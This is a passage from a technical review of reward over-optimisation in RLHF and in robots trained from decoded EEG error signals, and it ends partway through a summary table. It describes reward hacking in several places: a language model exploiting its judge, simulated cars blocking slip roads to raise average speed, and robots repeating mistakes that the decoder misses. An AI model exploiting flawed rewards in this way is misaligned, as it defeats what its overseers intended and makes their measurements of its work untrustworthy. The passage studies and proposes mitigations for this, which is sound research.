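The independence condition matters, and they illustrate this with a case in which true values are standard normal. Ordinary outputs, those with true values between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have none. The average true value is 0.74 among outputs that score at least 1, but only 0.34 among those that score at least 3, because most of the latter are ordinary outputs with large positive errors.

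Kwa and colleagues state that the average approaches zero as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because the ordinary outputs closest to the top of their range need the smallest favourable error to pass. Their broader point still holds, because the gain has a ceiling that it would not have if the errors were independent.

They also tested two reward models for language and found little sign of heavy tails. For ordinary text, the scores from Starling 7B, the larger of the two, were close to normally distributed. They then searched for strings to which it would give unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best string 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would raise its average score by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

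### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure over-optimisation without paying people to judge every policy, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. They called its score the gold reward. They used this model to pick the better answer in each of many pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They could then optimise a policy against a small model and check the result against the gold reward at any time.

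They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward, as in the example with 100 actions. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They measured each method's distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 when n is 100.

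The gold reward, measured from its starting value, closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it disappears. Gao and colleagues link α to the kind of loss in the first example, where some of the apparent gain is error, and they link β mainly to the policy producing outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

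The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

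Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, but the reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data gave a substantial improvement, but repeating the same data four times gave none.

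A larger policy gained less from training, probably because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with equal test losses withstood optimisation equally well, whatever their size. A test set may therefore help an experimenter choose between similar reward models, though it doesn't show when to stop optimising.

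Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward. KL divergence therefore doesn't measure optimisation consistently across methods, and a safe limit for one could be wrong for the other. The gold reward came from another language model, and Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any difference between people's labels and what those people want.

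### What later studies confirmed and revised

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on people's choices between answers. The researchers used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these judgements with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

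Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested seemed to have thin-tailed errors, so they had to explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They suggest that the errors depend on the true value, as in their example with ordinary outputs. They also allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors.

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal values with standard deviation σ. Any policy's gain is then at most

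σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Nothing is known about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal values is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average.

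The first example is consistent with the limit set by K. Choosing the best of 100 gives a K of 3.6, which allows a gain of at most 2.7, and a perfect reward model achieves 2.5. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

To test the prediction, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached on 128 new questions, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the data from 600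 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 per cent.

The pattern persisted when random noise changed 33.6 per cent of the labels, although the fit was a little looser. This supports the idea that a reward model can average out random errors in its training labels. But the comparison covers only the shape of the curve, not its height, so it does not show how much the noise reduced the reward. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

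The decline has been severe in some recent training runs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics fell from 71 to 31 per cent when its reward came from a network trained to judge reasoning steps. In another case, 43 per cent of the gain in such a reward disappeared when the researchers reworded the answers.

Robots that learn from images face the same problem. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that the evaluation of a visual reward model hid the model's errors on the behaviour that optimisation made more common. The paper also cites work in which a reward model rewarded a robot for handling the wrong object.

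### Correlated at the start

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that, before optimisation, has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The requirement of a positive correlation rules out a reward that is the opposite of the true reward, which would also make a policy worse but is not a reasonable proxy.

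The robot described earlier, whose decoder overlooks one kind of mistake, meets this definition. At the start, 50 per cent of its moves are right, with an average proxy reward of 0.70. Another 45 per cent are the mistake that the decoder usually catches, with an average of 0.21, and 5 per cent are the overlooked mistake, with an average of 0.80. The proxy correlates strongly with the true reward, at 0.86, but a policy that maximises the proxy makes the overlooked mistake every time, so its true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.

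This correlation uses each move's average proxy reward. Random decoder errors lower the correlation for single readings, but alone they would leave the correlation for averages at 1. The correlation here is below 1 because the decoder treats different mistakes unevenly.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σₚ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here σ and σₚ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average ratio of new to old probability, taken over the new policy's actions, minus 1. If a robot always makes the overlooked mistake, the mistake's probability has risen from 0.05 to 1, so χ² is 19. By the formula, the true reward could fall by 0.53, and it actually falls by 0.50.

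Their remedy subtracts a penalty of σₚ√(1 − r²) × √χ² from the proxy reward. For this robot, the best policy under the penalty makes the right move 88 per cent of the time and the overlooked mistake 12 per cent of the time. The robot still learns to make the overlooked mistake more often than before, but it improves overall.

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the choice of action in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy as measured by the usual penalty, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

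The table shows the median true reward in four of the five tests. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Diabetes | Pandemic policy | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
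| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | – |

In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads to keep motorway traffic moving freely. The χ² penalty prevented this and brought the result close to that of training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty also prevented reward hacking but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

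These figures use whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. An experimenter who cannot measure the true reward would have to use the formula, which requires estimating r from a sample of correctly labelled behaviour.

### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward about the same. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

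For the robot with the overlooked mistake, stopping the simplified training after n rounds produces exactly the same policy as training to completion with a KL penalty of weight 1/n. The best weight is about 1/7, and at 1/60 the robot makes the overlooked mistake almost every time. The penalty therefore works only if the experimenter chooses its weight well, and the experimenter can't use the proxy reward to choose it, because that reward keeps rising as the weight falls.

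Early stopping requires occasional checks against the true reward, such as careful human ratings of the robot's moves. By the formula for telling two actions apart, an experimenter would need about 100 ratings at each check to notice a fall from 80 to 70 per cent correct. That is feasible, but detecting a slower decline or a rare, dangerous mistake would take many more.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a KL penalty also limits how much a policy can learn. They instead penalise the squared size of the policy gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward. Such peaks can be errors, because if two nearly identical actions deserve similar scores but get very different ones, at least one score must be wrong.

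They report that this worked better than a KL penalty in several language-model tasks. In one, a small model learned school mathematics with another model judging its answers. Without the new penalty, the gradient grew suddenly just as the small model began to exploit the judge, and the true reward collapsed, which did not happen with the penalty.

Their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed variation, so it fits a robot arm better than a language model. They acknowledge that it does not cover broad regions where the reward is uniformly wrong. For example, an observer who likes every unsafe shortcut would create a wide plateau of false rewards, and avoiding sharp peaks would not keep the robot off it.

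### Several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting from the average a penalty proportional to the variance between the models. The average offers the least protection, because one model's large overestimate can make a bad output look good. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model does not overestimate the output.

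The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. In the example with 100 actions, averaging nine reward models with independent errors would raise the true value of the chosen action from 1.8 to 2.4, close to the 2.5 of a perfect reward. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. Averaging two independent reward models would raise the true value only to 2.0.

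Ensembles also take more memory and computing than a single reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating the uncertainty from one reward model instead, which would reduce both. But neither method can detect an error that every reward model it uses makes confidently.

An experimenter could train separate reward models on brain signals from different volunteers. Disagreement between the models might reveal a move that only some people dislike, or one that is unlike anything in the training data. It would not reveal a misunderstanding that all the volunteers shared.

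### Fresh labels

Collecting new labels on the policy's latest behaviour addresses the cause of the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Four stages would give about 2.4 times the gain of a single reward model at the distance where the single model would peak, assuming α and β stay the same at every stage. New labels would not remove the loss from selecting for random error, which α already includes.

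Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated relabelling with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. Over-optimisation generally decreased with each round, but the gains became small after the third, and every method they tried still left some over-optimisation after the fourth.

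Keeping all the earlier labels worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how much the policy could learn. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. An experimenter should therefore start relabelling before the robot's behaviour visibly deteriorates.

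### When the robot leaves the calibration data

Unlike a fixed reward model, a live brain-signal decoder gets new evidence from the observer when the robot's behaviour changes. If the robot begins handing over objects at five times the familiar speed, the observer sees it and can react. The decoder only has to recognise that reaction, though it may fail if the response is delayed, mixed with a startle, or unlike the responses to staged mistakes.

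A reward model fitted to decoded labels gets no such evidence after the observer leaves. It has to extrapolate how people would react to the faster handover, and its prediction may be badly wrong even if the decoder made no mistakes during calibration.

Decoder errors make the problem worse when there are few labels for each move. Suppose the reward model averages three decoded labels for each of 100 wrong moves, and the decoder has the 27 per cent false-reward rate of Xu and colleagues' maze. There is an 86 per cent chance that at least one wrong move is labelled as rewarded all three times. With six labels for each move, the chance that at least one is labelled as rewarded every time is about 4 per cent. A network that shares information between similar moves would be less vulnerable, but sharing also lets it apply a pattern to moves where the pattern does not hold.

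Shifts in the observer's state can have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift during feedback could pass into a reward model and then into the policy. With a KL penalty of weight λ, a false bonus of Δr multiplies the relative odds of an output by e^(Δr/λ). If tired observers gave one kind of move a false bonus of 0.1 and λ were 0.05, that move would become 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. This is a proposed mechanism and calculation, not a measured effect on a trained policy.

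Decoding a bodily signal into a probability limits the harm from heavy tails. No move can receive a reward above 1, so one freak reading cannot outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. A reward based directly on skin conductance or scalp voltage would lack this protection, because a loose sensor can produce an enormous value. A network fitted to decoded probabilities also needs a limit on its output, since a straight-line fit can exceed 1, as the handover example shows.

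Staying close to the starting policy is less useful for a robot than for a language model, because a language model usually starts competent, whereas Iturrate and colleagues' robot arm started by moving at random. The behaviour shown during calibration would be a better reference. Four-fifths of those moves were right, so a policy that always moved correctly would have a χ² of only 0.25 relative to that reference for a single move. If only a quarter had been right, the figure would be 3.

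Relabelling is possible but takes time. At 1.5 seconds a move, 1,000 new decoded labels take 25 minutes of watching, and each label carries much less information than one from Wolf and colleagues' gold model. Mixing in unfamiliar moves would help show whether the decoder still works on them, if the experimenter knows which of those moves are right.

It is uncertain whether anyone has measured over-optimisation against a bodily signal. Iturrate and colleagues' arm experiment was not designed to measure it. The runs were short, and the learned values were stored in a table, with no extrapolation to unfamiliar moves. Kim, Shin and Lee replayed recordings, so they could not test how an observer would react to the behaviour their simulated robot learned.

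Xu and colleagues' maze would suit such a measurement because the right moves are known. An experimenter could fit reward models to different amounts of decoded feedback, train a policy against each one for much longer than usual, and plot the share of right moves against the proxy reward. The volunteers would need to watch only once. Fitting a second set of reward models to the correct labels would separate errors caused by the decoder from errors caused by too little data.

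## Experiments in which bodily signals trained a policy

Programs have learned small tasks from live brain responses alone, such as reaching one of 13 positions or matching three gestures to three movements. For harder tasks, researchers have mostly combined the decoded signal with an error-free task reward, and the agents usually learned faster. But in several of these experiments, people were not responding to the behaviour of the agent being trained, so the results do not show how an observer's blind spots would affect that agent. All the experiments below used EEG.

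### Brain responses as the only reward

The robot arm experiment was the last of three with the same twelve volunteers. In the first, a cursor moved left or right along a row of nine positions. In the second, a simulated arm moved among 13 positions, and in the third, the real arm did the same. The decoder's average accuracy was between 72 and 75 per cent in each experiment.

The cursor and both arms each reached the target an average of 12 or 13 times per 100-move run, while random movement reached it about twice. Late in the runs, the cursor took 1.19 times as many moves as the shortest route required, and the arms took about 2 times as many as required. Some of the extra moves were by design, because the controllers always made at least a fifth of their moves at random. If half of those random moves went towards the target, an otherwise perfect controller would take 1.25 times as many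 moves as the shortest route required. The cursor's controller had therefore learned nearly all it could, while the arms' controllers still favoured some wrong moves.

These tasks were small enough for a noisy reward to work quickly. A row of nine positions allows only 16 different moves, so 100 moves gave the learner about six tries of each. With a decoder that classifies both correct and incorrect moves accurately 74 per cent of the time, it takes about five tries of each move to distinguish one that is always correct from one that is always incorrect.

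The experimenters also calculated how many correct moves a controller would learn from random rewards of +1 and −1. The cursor's controller did better than this after 10 moves and the arms' controllers after 15, so the decoded rewards must have contained useful information. The real arm reached targets that were not in the calibration about as often as those that were.

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used ErrPs to teach a robot what hand gestures meant. People gestured left, right or forward, and the robot chose one of three movements. Seven people taught a simulated robot and seven taught a real one; two people did both. The decoder's balanced accuracy averaged 91 per cent with the simulated robot and 90 per cent with the real one, which gives a J of about 0.8 in both cases.

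The task was a contextual bandit, in which each choice earns its own reward and does not affect the next situation. This removes the credit assignment problem and any incentive to prolong an episode. The LinUCB algorithm predicted the reward for each movement from four numbers describing which way the palm faced and how closed the hand was. It added a bonus for movements it had rarely tried with similar gestures, and chose the movement with the highest total.

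The simulated robot made fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first. The researchers report a p-value just under 0.016, the lowest their test can give with seven people, which occurs only if all seven sessions improved. The real robot also improved, but its second stage lasted only 15 actions, so they did not test the difference.

It is less clear how much of this learning came from brain signals. To avoid a long run of early mistakes, the researchers gave the algorithm another person's examples of every gesture before each session, with simulated perfect feedback. One person also taught the robot without this preparation, and learning remained stable. A group with the same preparation but random feedback would have shown what the ErrPs added.

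Missed mistakes seemed to do more harm than false alarms. The decoder's detection rate for mistakes had a correlation of −0.90 with the number of mistakes the real robot made, but there was no such correlation for the simulated robot. Seven people are too few to be sure, and the detection rate is uncertain when a robot makes few mistakes, because the decoder has few chances to detect them. But the result makes sense, because the robot is rewarded for a missed mistake and so becomes more likely to repeat it.

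### A perfect reward with a noisy input

*Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a similar bandit that learns to tell from brain signals whether a person is imagining moving the left or right hand. In the proposed system, an ErrP after a wrong guess would provide the reward. The experiments instead used the true answers, which amounts to assuming that an ErrP decoder never makes a mistake.

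The results therefore provide no evidence about how much reward error the program could tolerate. There were only two possible answers, so a perfect verdict on either one identified the correct answer, and the program received as much information as it would have from ordinary labelled examples.

The program learned reasonably well from a public set of recordings from nine people, though it stayed close to chance with two of them. The researchers also designed a faster task, in which people steered a snake around a screen by imagining hand movements, with about two seconds for each step. They recorded 30 people and analysed 21, but only a few showed clear differences between imagining left-hand and right-hand movements. They then tested the program on eight people who showed at least some difference. It did very well with one and poorly with most of the others.

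This failure came from the input, since the reward was perfect. Two seconds may have been too short for people to follow the game, prepare and imagine a movement, and none of them had practised. The snake turned the wrong way in 5 per cent of trials, and these errors produced a recognisable average ErrP, so the fast pace seems to have disrupted the imagined movements more than the error responses.

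The researchers hope such a program could adapt as a person's brain signals change over time. Their test on the snake game could not show this, because they shuffled the trials before dividing them into training and test sets, so both sets contained a mix of early and late trials.

### Brain responses alongside a task reward

Xu and colleagues trained an agent to navigate a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. The maze gave a reward only at the end, for winning or losing, so an agent without other feedback had to reach the target by chance before it could learn anything. They tested two ways of using brain responses from five people as extra feedback.

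The first method, called full access, subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the decoder detected an ErrP after a move. The second collected all the feedback in advance. People watched 10 or 20 attempts at the maze generated by a search program, and the researchers fitted an auxiliary reward to the decoded responses. The program favoured moves that had worked before but kept trying others, so the attempts covered much of the maze without straying too far from good routes.

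Xu and colleagues report that the second method made training 2.25 times faster, measured by the number of games played until the agent had won 32 in a row. The method used an average of 506 labels per person, 75.56 per cent fewer than the 2,070 for full access. The agent also learned faster than it did with full access.

The second method used fewer labels, but it also turned them into a smoother reward and reduced the weight of that reward during training. Any of these changes could explain why it outperformed a fixed penalty for every alarm, so the result does not show that fewer labels are better. With the maze decoder's error rates, the fixed penalty would fall on about 30 per cent of correct moves.

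For the full-access results, the researchers probably reused recorded responses instead of having people react live. At 1.5 seconds a move, 2,070 labels would take 52 minutes, but each session lasted less than 15. The learning curves also average ten runs, so each person would have had to watch for almost nine hours.

To make the auxiliary reward less sensitive to decoder errors, Xu and colleagues assumed that a person judges moves according to a policy of their own. They wrote the probability of choosing a move under that policy as π(a | s). For each labelled move, the fit tries to maximise

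π(a | s) if the decoder detected no ErrP, and 1 − π(a | s) if it did

If the decoder penalizes right moves at a rate of e₁, the average upward push from a right move is therefore 1 − 2e₁ times what it would be with perfect labels. If it rewards wrong moves at a rate of e₀, the average downward push from a wrong move is scaled by 1 − 2e₀. With the maze decoder's error rates, these factors are 0.40 and 0.46, so the labels still push in the right direction on average.

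The researchers compared this approach with a network that learned to predict the labels, using responses from two people whose decoders were 71 and 78 per cent accurate. Their approach learned faster for both people, and the simpler network lost more of its advantage over no feedback when the labels were less accurate. The experiment illustrates the method, but two people are too few to show how its benefit depends on decoder accuracy.

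### Guidance without a decoded reward

In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, a simulated wheeled robot had to cross an area of 11 by 12 metres and reach a fixed goal without hitting obstacles. A person watched it move while a small network learned, from about 1,000 decoded brain responses, which moves the person seemed to approve of. The decoded responses were not part of the robot's reward. Collecting them would take 25 minutes at the calibration pace of one move every 1.5 seconds.

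Reinforcement learning then began, using the task's own reward. In some episodes, the small network chose the robot's moves, which made the robot more likely to find the goal and earn a reward. The share of these episodes fell steadily to zero, after which the robot acted only on what it had learned from the task reward.

The researchers report that the robot learned to reach the goal reliably, while a robot trained on the task reward alone either failed to avoid obstacles or failed to reach the goal. Guidance also worked better than a more detailed, hand-designed reward. The decoder's accuracy ranged from 55 to 75 per cent across people. Each figure came from only about 48 test moves, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the worst decoder's accuracy may have been close to chance.

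This design keeps decoder errors out of the final objective. If the network misreads the observer, the robot wastes time exploring bad routes, but it earns no reward for taking them. But the robot cannot learn preferences that the task reward leaves out, such as staying farther from fragile objects, because the observer's influence ends with the guided episodes.

### Replayed brain responses

Kim, Shin and Lee used a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a can on a table with four obstacles and put it on a marked spot. They trained the arm with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past experience for reuse and encourages some randomness in the arm's actions. Each run lasted 150 episodes of 1,000 steps.

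The researchers compared three rewards. The sparse reward depended only on success and collisions. The dense reward also measured how closely the arm followed a path they considered best. The third combined the sparse reward with 1 − p, where p is the decoder's estimated probability of an error-related potential (ErrP). Most of the 12 decoders were between 70 and 90 per cent accurate.

| Stage of training | Success, sparse reward | Success, decoded responses added | Success, dense reward |
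|---|---|---|---|
| First 50,000 steps | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Next 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Last 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Kim, Shin and Lee call the decoded and dense rewards comparable. The dense reward has the better average at every stage, but the final averages have standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.45, so the gap between them is uncertain. The improvement over the sparse reward is much clearer.

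However, the brain responses came from an earlier study in which 12 people watched a real robot, not the simulated arm. Kim, Shin and Lee divided those recordings into epochs, short stretches of EEG around a single event, and replayed them during training. They trained each person's decoder on recordings from the other 11 people, so it was not trained on the recordings it had to decode.

A run had 150,000 steps, which would have required 83 hours of EEG if each step had used a new two-second epoch. The researchers must therefore have reused epochs or given feedback at only some steps.

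### Matching recordings to actions

What the result means depends on how the researchers chose an epoch for each action. They say they fed "time-aligned epochs" to the decoder, but give no rule for matching an epoch to what the simulated arm had just done. The follow-up paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, describes streaming the epochs in sequence but also gives no matching rule.

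One possibility is replay by label, in which a program would judge each action of the simulated arm as right or wrong, then draw a random epoch recorded after an action of the real robot with the same label. If the decoder misses 27 per cent of one person's error epochs, it would also miss 27 per cent of the simulated arm's errors, whether the arm knocked over a bottle, drifted slowly off course or failed to close its gripper.

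Replaying recordings by label would therefore guarantee that the reward errors were random. Every mistake would draw on the same set of recordings, so the arm could not find one that observers tend to miss. It also could not bore, startle or distract anyone.

Such an experiment would still test whether a learning algorithm can cope with a realistic amount of random error. But the program that evaluated the actions would already provide an accurate reward for every step, which the brain signals were meant to replace. The researchers could get much the same result by flipping that program's outputs at the decoder's error rates.

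If the epochs played in order regardless of what the arm did, the decoded reward would contain no information about the arm's actions and J would be zero. In episodes of fixed length, the reward would add the same average total to every policy. That would make a rise in success from 0 to 0.39 hard to explain, so it seems more likely that the epochs were matched to the arm's actions in some way. Training the arm on the same epochs in shuffled order would settle the question.

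The result cannot show that the arm learned what people wanted. The arm took less direct paths with decoded feedback than with the dense reward (efficiency 0.59 versus 0.74), which Kim, Shin and Lee attribute to people's preference for routes that stay clear of obstacles. But the people in the recordings had never seen this arm or these obstacles, and training on the sparse reward gave nearly the same efficiency, 0.60.

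### How much weight to give the signal

When an experimenter adds a decoded reward to a task reward, the weight w decides how much the decoder can influence the agent:

total reward = task reward + w × decoded reward

Kim, Shin and Lee tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and 0.7 gave the highest returns. The follow-up paper, published four months later, tested weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on a similar task, and 0.3 gave the best results.

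| Weight in the follow-up | Success rate | Standard deviation | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.86 |

The averages suggest that some feedback helps and too much does harm, but the scores vary very widely around them. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.37 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.48. The reported standard deviation is 0.45, so most of the individual scores must have been near 0 or near 1.

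The gain of 0.15 at the best weight would be about two standard errors if each row summarised 60 independent runs, five for each of 12 people, but little more than half a standard error if each row summarised only five runs. The researchers also picked the highest of five results, which tends to exaggerate the gain. They later used a weight of 0.3 for all 12 people and report faster learning for nearly all of them, which is better evidence that the signal helped than the difference between any two rows.

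The paper attributes the low success and few collisions at a weight of 0.5 to excessive caution. This is plausible because an arm that tries to avoid penalties might avoid difficult movements. But the standard deviation for collisions was about 15, so a difference of less than one collision means little. The paper also claims that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but average collisions were higher than the sparse baseline at weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

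The two studies may have found different best weights for several reasons. The first defined the decoded reward as 1 − p and trained for 150,000 steps, while the second used 0.5 − p and trained for 250,000. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, but it can affect how a neural network learns, particularly early in training. The sparse baseline had almost no success in the first study and a success rate of 0.22 in the second. An agent that never succeeds on its own might benefit from a stronger signal.

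The weight w is meaningful only relative to the task reward. Doubling the success bonus and the collision penalty has the same effect on the ranking of policies as halving w. An experimenter therefore cannot reuse a weight of 0.3 or 0.7 on another robot without considering the size of that robot's other rewards.

### Keeping the weight small

A small weight limits how much task reward the agent can sacrifice to please the decoder. Let R be a policy's average total task reward and H its average total decoded reward. An agent that maximises R + wH will give up some R only if it gains at least as much in wH. It therefore cannot lose more than

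w × (highest possible H − lowest possible H)

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the decoded reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and finishing the task earns a bonus of 5. With a weight of 0.1, the decoded reward adds at most 2 over the episode, so a policy that fails the task can never score higher than one that finishes it. With a weight of 0.3, it can add up to 6, so a decoder that is badly wrong about some behaviors could make failure more rewarding than success.

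This limit holds for both systematic and random errors, but it weakens as episodes get longer. Over 1,000 steps, a weight of 0.3 allows a difference of up to 300. Most decoders would produce much smaller differences, but a weight that looks small at each step may still dominate the total.

This protection also makes the feedback less helpful to the agent. With a weight of 0.1 and the maze decoder's J of 0.43, a right move earns only 0.043 more than a wrong one on average. Collision penalties or soft actor-critic's incentive for randomness can easily outweigh that difference. The agent may then take almost as long to find its first success as it would without feedback.

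### Reducing the weight during training

Xu and colleagues started with a large weight and reduced it after every episode e:

w(e) = 3 × e^(−e/80)

The base of the exponential is the mathematical constant e, and the e in the exponent is the episode number. The weight is 3 at the start, 1 after 88 episodes and 0.02 after 400. The decoded signal can therefore guide the agent strongly before it has found the target, and its influence fades as the task reward takes over. Without this decay, training was much less stable and took longer.

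Decaying the decoded reward also makes sense because, as an agent improves, a growing share of its penalties are false alarms. The signal therefore fades at about the time it becomes less informative. But an agent that the decoder has already misled may not recover. If it has settled into a routine that never reaches the target, it receives no task reward to correct it once the decoded reward is gone.

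Kim, Shin and Lee suggest the opposite schedule, starting with a low weight to encourage exploration and raising it later to emphasise human preferences. The signal can fade if it is only a hint about how to complete the task, but if it is the only source of information about how much space people want around a robot, that preference will fade too. Raising the weight late preserves the preference but gives the agent a stronger incentive to exploit the decoder's errors when genuine mistakes have become rare.

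### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping adds a reward that cannot change which policy is best, however inaccurate the signal behind it. The experimenter gives each state s a score, its potential Φ(s), and adds a reward for moving from s to s′ of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1, position A has a potential of 0.2 and position B has 0.8. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.6 and moving back gives −0.6, so a robot that shuttles between them gains nothing. With an ordinary decoded reward, every false reward it received while shuttling would add to its total.

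The same cancellation applies to a whole episode. After discounting, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change that amount, so the ranking of policies by task reward stays the same.

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a poor potential can still slow learning. If a decoder leads the experimenter to give a dead end a high potential, the agent will keep going there until it learns that the later loss cancels the early gain. Potential-based shaping also cannot teach a preference that is missing from the task reward, because it does not change how policies rank.

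Potential-based shaping is also an imperfect fit for ErrPs, because the potential function scores situations, while an ErrP is a response to a move. Xu and colleagues note that designers typically have to specify the function beforehand, which has mostly restricted the method to small or simple sets of states.

Their own auxiliary reward turns out to be partly potential-based. They calculated it from Q(s, a), the value that the fitted model of the observer gives to a move, and a correction t(s) that depends only on the state:

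auxiliary reward = Q(s, a) + t(s) − γ × max[Q(s′, a′) + t(s′)]

The maximum is over the moves a′ available in the next state. If V(s) is the highest value of Q(s, a) + t(s) in a state, the same reward can be written as

[Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′)] + [V(s) − γV(s′)]

The second bracket has the form of potential-based shaping, with −V as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. The first is zero for the move the model ranks highest and negative for every other move. If decoder errors make the model rank a wrong move highest, the first bracket penalises the right one.

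The correction t(s) cancels out of the first bracket, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking of moves. It can still make the reward smoother and speed up learning, as it did in Xu and colleagues' tests. Reducing the weight over time partly protects against wrong rankings, because the penalty for the right move shrinks along with the rest of the auxiliary reward.

### What these experiments leave untested

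The table shows whether people were responding to the agent that learned from them.

| Experiment | Role of the signal | Responses to the learning agent? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm experiment, real arm | Only reward | Yes | Random movement, about 2 targets in 100 moves | About 13 targets |
| Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, simulated robot | Only reward after preparation | Yes | First half of the session | Fewer mistakes in the second half |
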